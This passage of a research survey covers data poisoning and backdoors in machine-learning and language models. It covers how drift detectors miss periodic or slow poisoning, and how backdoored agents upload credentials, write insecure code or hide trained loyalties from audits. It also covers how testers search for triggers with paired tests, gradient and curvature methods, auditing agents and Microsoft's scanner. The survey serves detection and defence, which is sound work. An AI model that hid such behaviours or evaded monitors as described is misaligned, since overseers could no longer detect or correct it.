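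Coherent poison did more harm than scattered poison, with far fewer examples. On Hyperplane, the coherent attacks inserted 0.25% to 2.5% as many examples as the stream contained, at most a tenth as many as the scattered attacks, yet every detector scored lower against them. Of the two protective additions, limiting extreme examples helped more against scattered poison, and the noise model helped more against coherent groups. When the researchers supplied labels for only 5% to 30% of the examples, all the detectors did worse, but the new one still scored highest.

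These results show that a detector can resist some poison while still adapting to change, but not that it can identify an attack. It has no separate alarm for poison, and the study measured the classifier's performance, not how many alarms were attributed to the right cause. The attacks were also much cruder than a backdoor with a rare trigger. If an attacker maintained a consistent false pattern for months, the assumption that attacks are brief would no longer hold, and the detector might learn the pattern as valid drift.

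In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) directly compared a drift detector's alarms with the poisoned examples. They trained five kinds of classifier on a stream of network traffic from internet-connected devices, poisoned the training examples by changing labels or adding random noise to the features, and ran the detector, EDDM, on the classifiers' output. In one run with noise in 40% of the training examples, EDDM raised 24 alarms, only one of which coincided with a poisoned example. In the runs with changed labels, none of the alarms coincided with a poisoned example.

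The overlap figures are hard to interpret. If alarms had fallen at random in a stream where 40% of the examples were poisoned, about ten of the 24 would have hit a poisoned example, but none did. In another run, Nwokoye and colleagues changed every training label and the detector raised ten alarms, again with no overlap. That is possible only if the alarms and the poisoned examples were in different parts of the data, or if the matching used some narrower rule. The alarm counts are easier to use. One classifier, a Hoeffding tree, produced 13 alarms and 94.2% accuracy both on clean data and when 40% of the labels were wrong. Judging by the published precision and recall, it appears to have assigned everything to the most common class, which would explain why the wrong labels made no difference. The researchers conclude that an alarm is not proof of poisoning. They have not yet repeated the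 runs or tested for statistical significance.

Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, tried to classify individual inputs as drifted or malicious. They considered security software that retrains on newly collected data, some of which an attacker has modified to avoid detection. They assumed the worst case, that the model is already poisoned. Their test adds increasing amounts of random noise to an input and records how the model's output changes. The output may change differently for an input that an attacker has carefully adjusted than for one that is merely new, because noise can disrupt the adjustment.

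Yudin and colleagues tried this on a network intrusion detector and an Android malware detector, and found "strong signals" that separated malicious inputs from drifted ones. Methods designed to detect only one kind missed the other. The researchers call the results preliminary, and later research has not solved the problem. *ADAPT* (2025), which presents a method for keeping malware detectors up to date, lists targeted poisoning of the update data as an open challenge. Noise is also less obviously useful for a language model, where a poisoned document may be an ordinary-looking page with one false claim.

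### Changes that detectors can't see

Some changes escape detection no matter how large they are. Many detectors compare the average distribution of data in two windows, such as the last week and the week before, so a change within a window can be averaged out. In *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2025), Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer worked out exactly which changes a given pair of windows will miss.

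Let P be the distribution of one kind of data and Q the distribution of another. At time t, the stream is a mixture:

D(t) = f(t) × P + (1 − f(t)) × Q

If f changes over time, the stream drifts. But a two-window detector sees no difference if the average of f is the same in both windows every time it compares them. For two adjacent sliding windows of length L, this happens whenever f repeats with period L:

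f(t) = f(t + L)

Suppose the appliance company compares each seven-day period with the previous one. If a saboteur submits false conversations only on Sundays, every period includes one Sunday of them. After two weeks, the averages match and the detector raises no alarm, even if Sunday's data are completely different from Monday's. The start of the campaign could still trigger an alarm, unless the saboteur increased the number of false conversations slowly.

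Some detectors compare recent data with a fixed reference from the past, and they miss a repeating pattern only if its average matches the reference. Others keep adding new data to the reference, and they miss a stream that varied during the initial period and then settled at that period's average. So if the false conversations were already present at a steady rate when monitoring began, no later comparison will reveal them.

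Hinder and colleagues tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 examples, with 500 runs for each combination of stream and detector. They recorded the smallest p-value in each run, where a value near zero means the detector found a change. On a periodic stream designed to evade adjacent sliding windows, the middle 80% of runs gave values between 0.27 and 0.39, so the detector missed the change. A detector with a growing reference gave values of 0.00 on the same stream. On a stream designed to evade the growing reference, the results reversed.

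Combining the two designs should therefore help. A change has to repeat forever to evade the sliding windows but stop after the initial period to evade the growing reference, so with unlimited data no change can evade both. Real detectors have limited data, though, and can still miss a small change because of noise. The attacker also needs to know the window length, and Hinder and colleagues caution that these evasive streams may be numerically unstable.

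The same blind spot can be useful. Pressure in a water network changes between day and night and between weekdays and weekends, but engineers want an alarm only for leaks. The detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but with one-week windows it mostly ignored them and flagged the leak. Any monitoring system that ignores a regular, harmless pattern this way will also ignore an attack that follows the same pattern.

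### When the detector selects the training data

Drift alarms and poisoning are especially closely linked in malware detection. Malware changes constantly, so some systems use a drift detector to find the most unusual new files, ask human analysts to label them, and retrain on the results. An attacker who wants to poison the next model can create files that look unusual enough to be selected.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied attacks on a whole monitoring system, using Bodmas, a collection of Windows programs, and Androzoo, a collection of Android apps. A classifier labelled each new file as malicious or harmless, and one of two drift detectors, CADE or Transcendent, ranked the files by how unusual they were. In most experiments, analysts inspected the 500 most unusual files, about 8% of the month's files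 in Bodmas and 12% in Androzoo. A malicious file evaded detection only if the classifier labelled it harmless and it ranked below the files that analysts inspected.

The attacker knew a tenth of the original training files and couldn't change any labels. They added a trigger, such as unused space at the end of a file, to harmless programs and uploaded them to a service that security companies use as a source of training data. Analysts would correctly label these programs harmless, so checking the labels doesn't stop the attack. A model trained on the programs could then classify malware with the same trigger as harmless.

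Against the classifier alone, 100 poisoned Bodmas files gave attack success rates between 87.1% and 100%, depending on which model the attacker had used to design the trigger. These figures overstate the poison's effect, because the same triggers fooled an unpoisoned classifier 95.6% to 100% of the time by making malware resemble harmless software. Weaker triggers give a better measure. In Androzoo, a trigger that changed 50 features fooled the clean classifier about 72% of the time and a classifier poisoned with 4,000 files about 87% of the time. In Bodmas, 1,000 poisoned files raised the weakest trigger's success rate by at most eight percentage points, and in one case lowered it.

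Once the drift detector CADE was added, using more poisoned files could make the whole attack less successful. CADE compresses each file into a short list of numbers, from which it must be able to reconstruct the original, and treats files far from the centre of every known class as drifted. As the number of poisoned files grows, there isn't enough room near the centre of the harmless class to keep them all distinct, so training moves files with the trigger outwards. In one Bodmas experiment, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 raised the average distance of the attacker's malware from that centre from 1.15 to 2.33. The greater distance made the malware more likely to be treated as drifted and reach an analyst.

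This protection depends on the detector's design. The doubling occurred in a network that compressed files to eight numbers. In one that used 128, the corresponding distance barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.59. Transcendent scores files partly by their distance from the boundary between malicious and harmless, so it may rate a file as typical even when CADE rates it as unusual. Yang and colleagues also assumed that all the files added during retraining came from the attacker, whereas a real update would contain many others. Still, the experiments give a reason to keep drift detectors in a security system. A backdoor is useful to the attacker only when an input contains the trigger, and that input may be unusual enough for a detector to send it to a person.

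### Does sudden change mean an attack?

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on protecting AI data (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). The agencies call the distinction between drift and poisoning "crucial". They say gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while changes that are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" are more likely to be an attack, since attackers often want quick and significant results.

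The guidance presents this as a likelihood, and several of its own examples of drift are sudden. A data supplier might switch from miles to kilometres, which would change every distance at once. After a merger, employees might access systems in new ways that a security model misclassifies as an intrusion. Khan and Sadaoui also cite new market regulations, equipment failures and the COVID-19 pandemic. A monitoring team that treated each of these as an attack would reject the data its model needed most.

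Poisoning can also be slow. Suppose the saboteur adds conversations about heating gradually, so that heating's share of conversations grows by 0.1 percentage points a week. From one week to the next, the population stability index never exceeds about 0.00001. After two years, heating makes up 20.4% of conversations, and more than a tenth of all the data are planted. Even compared with the original data, the index is only 0.087, below the usual alarm level. A graph would show a gradual rise in questions about heating, which a growing heater business would also produce. Counting claims about extension leads separately would reveal more, if someone had thought to monitor them.

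Even if the rule is right on average, it may provide little evidence in a particular case. Suppose one in a hundred performance problems comes from poisoning, and 80% of poisoning cases but only 30% of the others appear suddenly. The chance that a sudden problem is an attack is then:

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.30) ≈ 2.6%

The real rates are unknown, but documented attacks are rare and sudden software changes are common. A sudden change is therefore worth investigating, but it isn't enough to conclude that someone has attacked the model.

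The rule also leaves out when the model last changed. Poison in training data can affect a model only through training. If the weights have stayed the same for six months and accuracy falls today, poisoned data collected last week can't be responsible. The cause must be a change in the inputs, the surrounding software or the correct answers, or a backdoor already in the weights that has just been triggered. A backdoor triggered by a date would cause this kind of sudden failure in an unchanged model. If accuracy fell right after retraining, poisoning of the new data is an obvious possibility, but so are a bad batch of labels and a mistake in the training code.

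To address drift, the guidance recommends regular retraining on current data, which can also let in poisoned data. It also recommends validating a model each time new data is added, recording where data came from, and having whoever changes the data sign the revision digitally. Unlike the shape of a graph, those records can link a sudden rise in conversations about heaters to a product launch or to a single account, though they can't establish that a statement is true.

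## Can a tester find a hidden trigger by trying inputs?

Random questions rarely contain a trigger, but a tester can add possible triggers to them. This works well when the real trigger is among the candidates and has a strong effect, but fails when nobody thinks to try it. It can also produce false positives, because many strings that no attacker planted make a model misbehave.

### The paired test

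The tester first chooses a harmful behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, such as recommending an extension lead for the heater. They then send the same prompts with and without a candidate trigger and change nothing else. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but poisoned examples teach it to agree with the user whenever the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it.

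Real results are less tidy, so the tester counts the prompts on which the two answers differ. Suppose a tester adds the word "urgent" to 150 questions about the heater. On 14 of them the chatbot recommends an extension lead only with the word, and on one it does so only without the word. If "urgent" had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, as with a coin toss. The probability that at least 14 of the 15 changes go in the harmful direction is:

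(15 + 1) / 2^15 ≈ 0.0005

Even a real effect may have nothing to do with poisoning, since "urgent" might make any chatbot give shorter answers and leave out warnings. If a clean control exists, the tester runs the same prompts on it and subtracts its change:

effect of poisoning = (suspect with − suspect without) − (control with − control without)

If the word raises the harmful rate from 1% to 10% on the suspect model and from 1% to 8% on the control, poisoning can account for only two percentage points of the suspect model's increase.

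A test that includes the trigger can give a clear result. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained software agents to upload the user's credentials to an outside server once the system date reached 2026. They gave the agents the same 1,000 requests twice, once with an earlier year and once with 2026. One agent based on Qwen3-8B uploaded the credentials on 99.7% of requests with the 2026 date and 0.6% with the earlier dates. A clean control, trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half, never uploaded them.

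Testers can use placebo prompts, which share only some features with a suspected trigger, to identify which part of a prompt matters. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt described it as one of several AI agents working together. It did so in nearly all of 108 trials. When the prompt used the jargon of multi-agent systems but described a single agent, the model wrote insecure code in none of 108 trials, so the vocabulary wasn't the trigger. Lack of supervision wasn't the trigger either, because the model wrote safe code every time the prompt described a single agent with no human reviewer, and insecure code in 105 of 108 trials when the prompt described a group of agents and promised human review.

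A public contest shows what can happen without placebos. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three large models with backdoors and invited people to find the triggers. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the entrant tushard found that adding "Current year: 2025." to one model's standing instructions made it write a login function that compared passwords as plain text. Without the line, the model compared hashed (scrambled) passwords. This closely resembled the dated backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, but the instruction "Hello." had the same effect, and so did the years 2020, 2024 and 2030, though not 2026. Jane Street later announced that the trigger was a grid of O's and dots representing a board in Conway's Game of Life, and that the model responded by working out the board's next state.

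### Which candidates, and where?

A tester can start with triggers like those in known attacks. Giving the model false dates, including future ones, can reveal a backdoor set for next year before then, and every month from 2020 to 2035 makes only 192 candidates. The tester can also try labels that indicate real use, such as the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives as the label used in *Sleeper Agents*. Other candidates include the names of companies, products and politicians, as well as different languages and writing styles.

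Models that work as agents also receive information that the user never types. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the standing instructions record the user's name, location and internet address. One trigger is the location Reykjavik, and another is any of 65,536 addresses in a particular range. A third depends on the language or register of the user's message. The experimenters change only one of these at a time. A company could test its own agent the same way by listing every field the agent receives and varying each in turn.

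A trigger may also work only in certain positions, such as at the start of a prompt but not at the end, or in the standing instructions but not in the user's message. When tushard moved the line about the year into the user's message, the effect disappeared. According to another entrant's account, *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs 1*, the Game of Life trigger worked when the grid was sent alone but not when "Solve this:" came before it. The usual method, adding candidates to ordinary questions, would have missed this trigger even with the right grid on the list. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a word such as "dormant" in the model's own earlier answer, so a test that sends one prompt per conversation never presents it.

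Attackers can also make a trigger depend on several conditions at once. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes triggers made of two or three ordinary words, which worked more than 96% of the time on average. Their false trigger rates on general questions were 0.3% or less, compared with about 1% for single-word triggers. A list of 24,000 words contains about 288 million pairs, too many to try unless one of the words has some effect alone. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds tool permissions and stored memories to the possible conditions and concludes that exhaustive testing is impossible. A tester with the model's weights may be able to extract a shorter list of candidate triggers from them, as Microsoft's scanner does.

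### How many hits are enough?

A tester who tries thousands of candidate triggers will find some that seem to work just by chance. Suppose a model shows the target behaviour on 1% of prompts whatever the tester adds, and the tester tries each candidate on 150 prompts. With a harmless candidate, the behaviour appears on 1.5 prompts on average, and there is about a 1.8% chance that it appears on five or more. Five would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the tester had tried only one candidate, but about 430 of 24,000 harmless candidates would reach five or more.

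The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of candidates:

0.05 / 24,000 ≈ 0.000002

The tester then needs the smallest number of hits whose probability falls below that figure. If n is the number of prompts and p the normal rate, the binomial distribution gives:

P(k or more hits) = sum from i = k to n of C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

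Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts from n. With 150 prompts and a normal hit rate of 1%, the probability of 10 or more hits is 0.0000033, which is slightly too high. The probability of 11 or more is 0.0000004, so the threshold is 11 hits, or 7.3% of the prompts.

A longer list of candidates raises the required number of hits surprisingly little. With 200 candidates, it would be eight. The amount of computing is a bigger problem, since testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts each requires 3.6 million responses, and a person or program has to score them all.

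A trigger that works on 95% of prompts will easily get the required 11 hits, but one that works on 5% has only about a 13% chance, so a weak backdoor will probably go unnoticed. The tester can improve the odds by retesting the 20 best candidates, including those that fell just short of 11 hits, on several hundred new prompts. The correction for this second round divides by 20 rather than 24,000.

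The normal rate matters far more than the length of the list. If random candidates produce the target behaviour on 53% of prompts, a harmless candidate gets about 80 hits out of 150, and the score needed to suggest a trigger rises to roughly 108, or 72%. A trigger that worked 70% of the time would usually score below that. At a normal rate of 97%, a harmless candidate has about a 1% chance of scoring 150 out of 150. Around 250 of the 24,000 candidates would do so, so even a perfect score would not be convincing.

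Scoring errors also raise the normal rate. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used a language model to classify whether conversations showed a target behaviour and checked 50 of its labels by hand. Five were wrong, all of them false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that all harmless candidates have the same underlying rate, which isn't true of real words. Passing the bar therefore shows that a candidate changes the model's behaviour, but not that somebody planted it.

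### ToxScreen

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this method in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 backdoored models from six openly available ones with one billion to 70 billion weights. For most models, they poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning examples, and for the others 5% or 1%. They also trained a clean control for each configuration.

The backdoors had four objectives. Some made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and some made it label harmful messages as safe. Others made its answers strongly negative, either in general or about one person. The simplest trigger was the word "pls". Another was the phrase "the year is 2027", with 2026 as the harmless version. Other triggers were various names for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", and a style in which the whole prompt imitated Generation Z slang. For the attack on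 one person, the trigger was a question about Elon Musk.

Hughes and colleagues assume a defender who has the weights and knows which harmful behaviour to look for. This defender doesn't have the training data or a trustworthy clean model to compare with, and doesn't know the trigger or even whether there is one. A companion post by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, explains why the defender must know the harmful behaviour. Ordinary models follow many conditional rules. For example, a model answers in Spanish if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", which works much like a backdoor but is harmless. A search for any input that changes behaviour would return a huge number of such rules.

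The researchers added the real trigger to about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, put each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. Across 28 combinations of model, objective and trigger, the real trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, a trigger for harmful compliance worked on 97% of prompts and ranked first. In some of the other cases, there was little to find because the backdoor barely worked. The strongest backdoor for negative answers worked only 5% of the time in OLMo-3-7B and 8% in the 70-billion-weight model.

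The count of 14 somewhat overstates the result. In one version of Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens already made the model label harmful messages as safe, so Hughes and colleagues call the trigger's first-place ranking "vacuous". In a Llama-3.1-8B model, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful prompts. Such tokens are jailbreaks, inputs that nobody planted but that get round a model's safety training. Where they were strong enough, they outranked the trigger, which came 23rd in one case and 345th in another.

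Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, and a company might reasonably refuse to use it. But careless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, and the defender they describe has no clean control to help distinguish it from poisoning.

The most important limitation is that the experimenters put the real trigger in the candidate pool and tested it at the position used in training. A real tester would have to guess both the trigger and its position. If a vocabulary has 130,000 tokens, a random draw of 24,000 has about an 18% chance of including a given token, and a draw of single tokens can't include a multi-token phrase such as "the year is 2027". ToxScreen therefore measures how well a trigger stands out once somebody tries it, which is an upper limit on how well the same search would do against an unknown trigger.

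### Why gradient search finds jailbreaks

A tester who has the model's weights can use them to guide the search. The standard method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts from a random string of tokens and a target output. ToxScreen used a string of five tokens and the target "Sure, here is", a typical start to a compliant answer. The algorithm calculates which token swaps should make the target more likely, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats, up to 300 times in ToxScreen.

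None of the gradient methods in ToxScreen recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, because the search rewards any string that makes the model comply. A great many strings do that, only one of them is the trigger, and the search does not favor it. Hughes and colleagues added a reward for suppressing the model's internal signs of refusal, which produced stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers.

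The method does better when the target output is peculiar to the backdoor. Jane Street's contest included a small practice model trained to spell out the golden ratio when given the first 15 digits of pi. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a gradient search for inputs that would produce the golden ratio, which zxsimon had already identified as the target output by other means. The search returned strings containing "pi", "digit" and "one". An ordinary model is unlikely to recite the golden ratio, so few other strings lead to it. The backdoor also didn't require the exact digits, and Jane Street said that general mentions of pi often triggered it.

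On the large models, zxsimon had to guess the target output. For the Game of Life model, zxsimon guessed the repeated word "ODE", and the search found a long string of mixed Chinese, English and punctuation that produced it. The result passed sensible checks; for example, the search couldn't find a reliable string for the same output on the model Jane Street had started from. But neither the string nor the output matches the backdoor that Jane Street described. A gradient search can find a quirk of a modified model and miss the planted behaviour.

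### Using curvature to separate triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues suspected that a jailbreak may weaken a model's usual refusal process, while a trigger may bypass it. They tried to measure this difference with a second derivative, or curvature.

Let B be a number that measures how strongly the model's internal activity on a prompt resembles its usual activity when refusing. B depends on the weights, θ, and on the input, x. Differentiating B by the weights shows how much the refusal signal depends on each of them. Differentiating again by the input shows how that dependence changes when the input changes slightly:

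M = ∂²B / (∂θ ∂x)

M is an enormous table of numbers. The researchers summarise it by its largest singular value, σ₁, which is the most that M can stretch any input change of unit length. They never have to write M out in full, because repeated multiplication gives σ₁ directly. Each candidate c then gets a ratio:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

On a prompt that the model refuses, σ₁ should be large. If a trigger bypasses the refusal process, σ₁ should fall and ρ should be well below 1. A tester can select the candidates with a high attack success rate, then keep only those with a low ρ. Hughes and colleagues report that this removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. In the companion post, a search combining curvature with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for the gradient methods.

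The paper flags candidates with a ρ of 0.70 or less in its method description and appendix, but uses a threshold of 0.80 in its results and graph. If σ₁ is 10 without a candidate and 7.5 with it, ρ is 0.75, and the candidate is flagged only under the 0.80 threshold. The paper doesn't report how many jailbreaks and triggers have a ρ between the two values, so the effect of the choice is unclear. Anyone using the method should set the threshold using models with known backdoors before testing a suspect model.

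A low ratio doesn't identify the exact trigger either. In a Llama-3.1-8B model with the Biden trigger, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also removed refusals, with attack success rates of up to 97%. Neither name was a planted trigger, but their ratios were between 0.14 and 0.22, far below both thresholds. The model had apparently learned a rule about prominent American politicians.

This kind of spread can let a tester find the backdoor without guessing the right name, but an attacker can reduce it. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage harmful political acts on behalf of one politician when the user already held extreme views. A version trained only on examples of the target behaviour also did this for other politicians in 19% of test conversations. After they added examples in which the model refused to help the others, the rate was 1% or less.

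### Signs that need no trigger

Since a trigger is hard to guess, researchers have also looked for side effects that appear without it. In ToxScreen, average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean controls, much as in earlier studies. Scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed more, by about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. Backdoors that removed refusals lowered these scores, and those that made answers negative raised them.

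Hughes and colleagues suggest that a defender could use such a shift as a warning. But they measured the shifts against a clean control, which their defender doesn't have. Pallakonda and colleagues found no useful shift when they ran the same benchmark on their credential-stealing agents. The poisoned Qwen3-8B agent scored within 0.3 points of its control, and both scored lower than the original model because of the fine-tuning itself.

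Pallakonda and colleagues had more success by raising the agents' temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its most likely next token. On requests without the trigger, the poisoned agents made the malicious upload at most 0.6% of the time at a temperature of zero, and 2% to 4% of the time at 2.0, a very high setting. The clean control never made it in 12,000 high-temperature trials. At a rate of 2%, the earlier formula gives a tester a 95% chance of seeing the upload within 150 requests without having to guess the trigger.

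That estimate assumes the tester will recognise the behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues tested only one upload command, which they had written themselves, and searched for its exact text. High temperature also makes models produce all kinds of odd text, which could hide a subtler target behaviour.

### Triggers that are topics

If a trigger is a topic, no list of words covers it. *Discovering backdoor triggers* describes training models to respond to concepts such as fruit or astrology, using prompts that an AI had rewritten to suggest the concept without its obvious words. In ToxScreen's attack, any question about Elon Musk was enough to trigger the backdoor, so nothing in the prompt was out of place. The strongest version of the attack produced negative answers about him every time.

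A tester can still run pairs by changing only the topic of the question. For the chatbot, that means asking "Can I use an extension lead with this?" about each of the forty products. But the correct answers may differ too. An extension lead may be fine for a lamp but not for another product, and a model might be more critical of one businessman than another because its training text was. The tester needs a reference for each topic, such as the manual or a clean control, before treating a difference as suspicious.

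One weakness of topic triggers is that, like Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger, they often work on examples the attacker never used, so a tester may need only the right concept. Wang and Mannby trained one model on nine kinds of clue that it was working with other agents and a second model on three, then tested both on five new kinds, such as messages between agents in a log file. The first model wrote insecure code in 97.6% of these trials and the second in 18.5%, though the second was also trained on fewer examples.

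### AI agents as auditors

Thinking of the right concept takes imagination and many conversations with the model, so researchers have started using AI agents for it. In July 2025, Anthropic described an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that this agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

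*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appeared in most conversations. Others depended on a condition, such as giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

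With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI to write many varied openings, let the suspect model continue them as plain text, and gave the agent all the results. A related tool had the suspect model write the user's side of the conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the condition for the feedback behaviour. With this tool, the agent identified that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, while ordinary chat rarely exposed it.

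Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Across all the tools, the agent's average success rate was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it, and 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. More tools didn't always help. One tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those, succeeding in only 22.3% of runs. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so these figures don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one.

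Triggers with narrow conditions are harder to find. Lamerton and Roger's models, trained to be secretly loyal to a politician, encouraged harmful acts in about 70% of conversations that met the right condition. Lamerton and Roger tried five simple techniques to expose the loyalty, including direct questions and partly written replies for the model to finish. In 1,800 responses from their four main models, none revealed the loyalty unless the questioner already knew which politician the model favoured. Knowing only the condition didn't help. Even with the politician's name, no technique succeeded more than 17% of the time. They also gave both the politician and the condition to Petri, an automated auditor that conducts whole conversations. It drew out the behaviour in 40% of conversations with their smallest model, but the same model without the hidden training produced similar answers in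 70%.

AI auditors can wrongly report hidden rules in clean models. Wang and Mannby gave an AI 36 samples of a model's work and asked whether the model had a hidden rule. It answered yes in all ten runs on the backdoored model and in nine of ten on the clean one. Its description of the rule was more useful, correctly naming the multi-agent setting in nine of the ten backdoored runs and in none of the clean ones. But the experimenters had included samples with and without that setting, so they had already supplied the right comparison.

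Detection rates are moderate when researchers limit false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an agent caught about half of malicious fine-tuning attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%. The agent could read the fine-tuning data and query the model from before and after fine-tuning. Audits have done better on models that do not conceal their behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to openly sabotage Anthropic and did not flag either of two harmless models.

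An AI auditor can identify a backdoored model much more easily when it has a clean one for comparison. In a pilot described in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), an AI examined small models with backdoors that changed where their generated code would send requests. Given a backdoored model and a clean one together, it told them apart in all 17 pairs. When judging one model alone, it flagged only two of the 17 backdoored models and none of 21 clean ones. It often noticed the changed output but didn't call it a backdoor because it hadn't found the trigger.

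## Can a backdoor be found by examining the model's weights?

A tester who has the model's files can look for a backdoor inside the model instead of guessing its trigger. Some methods examine the weights directly, while others run the model and record its internal activity. These methods work well on the kinds of backdoor they were designed to find, but researchers have tested few of them on other kinds.

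### Neural Cleanse

Wang and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse in 2019 to find backdoors in image classifiers. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class. Making a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign normally requires changing much of the picture, but if the attacker chose the speed limit sign as the backdoor's target, one small patch makes the classifier see a speed limit sign in almost any picture.

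For each class t, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that has this effect. It adjusts a mask m, which selects pixels, and a pattern Δ, which replaces them, to minimise:

loss(f((1 − m) × x + m × Δ), t) + λ × |m|

Here x is an ordinary image and f is the classifier. The loss is small when the classifier assigns the altered images to class t, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how much size matters. The tester repeats the search for every class and looks for one whose mask is much smaller than the rest:

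anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between the masks' sizes and their median size. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. If the median mask covers 100 pixels and the MAD is 8, a class whose mask covers 20 pixels has an index of about 6.7.

This doesn't carry over directly to language models. A classifier for ten road signs needs ten searches, but Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. Even 32,000 searches would cover only the first token of the target output, and there are about 10^45 possible outputs of ten tokens. An image search can also darken a pixel slightly and check whether that helps, but words can't be changed gradually. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni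 foras* that such methods also assume a fixed target class, while a backdoored agent writes out its harmful action token by token.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of this search by getting the model to output pieces of its training data. Language models memorise some of the text they train on, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well. The scanner runs the model without retraining it.

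The scanner first extracts memorised text. Chat models receive conversations with markers that show where each message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for how the model picks its words. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the outputs reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. Across the model families, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average.

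Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. It groups similar outputs and keeps fragments of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping fragments, so that "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" become "DEPLOY". The scanner cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five or ten tokens to produce candidate triggers.

The third step puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates three scores, with lower values more suspicious. One uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Let A(i, j) be the attention from token i to token j, averaged over several layers:

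attention score = average of A(i, j) over all prompt tokens i and candidate tokens j

An ordinary phrase at the start of a prompt usually affects how the model processes the rest. The backdoored models used very little information from the trigger when processing the rest of the prompt, as if they were handling the two separately.

Another score measures how undecided the model is about its next token. If p(v) is the probability of token v, the entropy is:

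H = −sum over all tokens v of p(v) × ln p(v)

The entropy is 2.08 nats when eight tokens are equally likely and zero when one token has all the probability. The scanner averages the entropy over the first tokens of the answer. A trigger that forces a fixed phrase lowers this average because one token at each step gets nearly all the probability. A candidate trigger that makes the model stop at once or repeat one token would also lower it, so the scanner penalizes both.

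The divergence score measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal answer. The scanner first records that answer as tokens b₁ to b_S. It then adds the candidate and calculates how probable the same tokens still are, where V is the size of the vocabulary:

divergence score = (1 / (S × ln V)) × sum over t of ln p_t(b_t)

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the score is about −0.06 if each token of the normal answer keeps a probability of 50%. If the candidate cuts each probability to 0.1%, the score is about −0.64.

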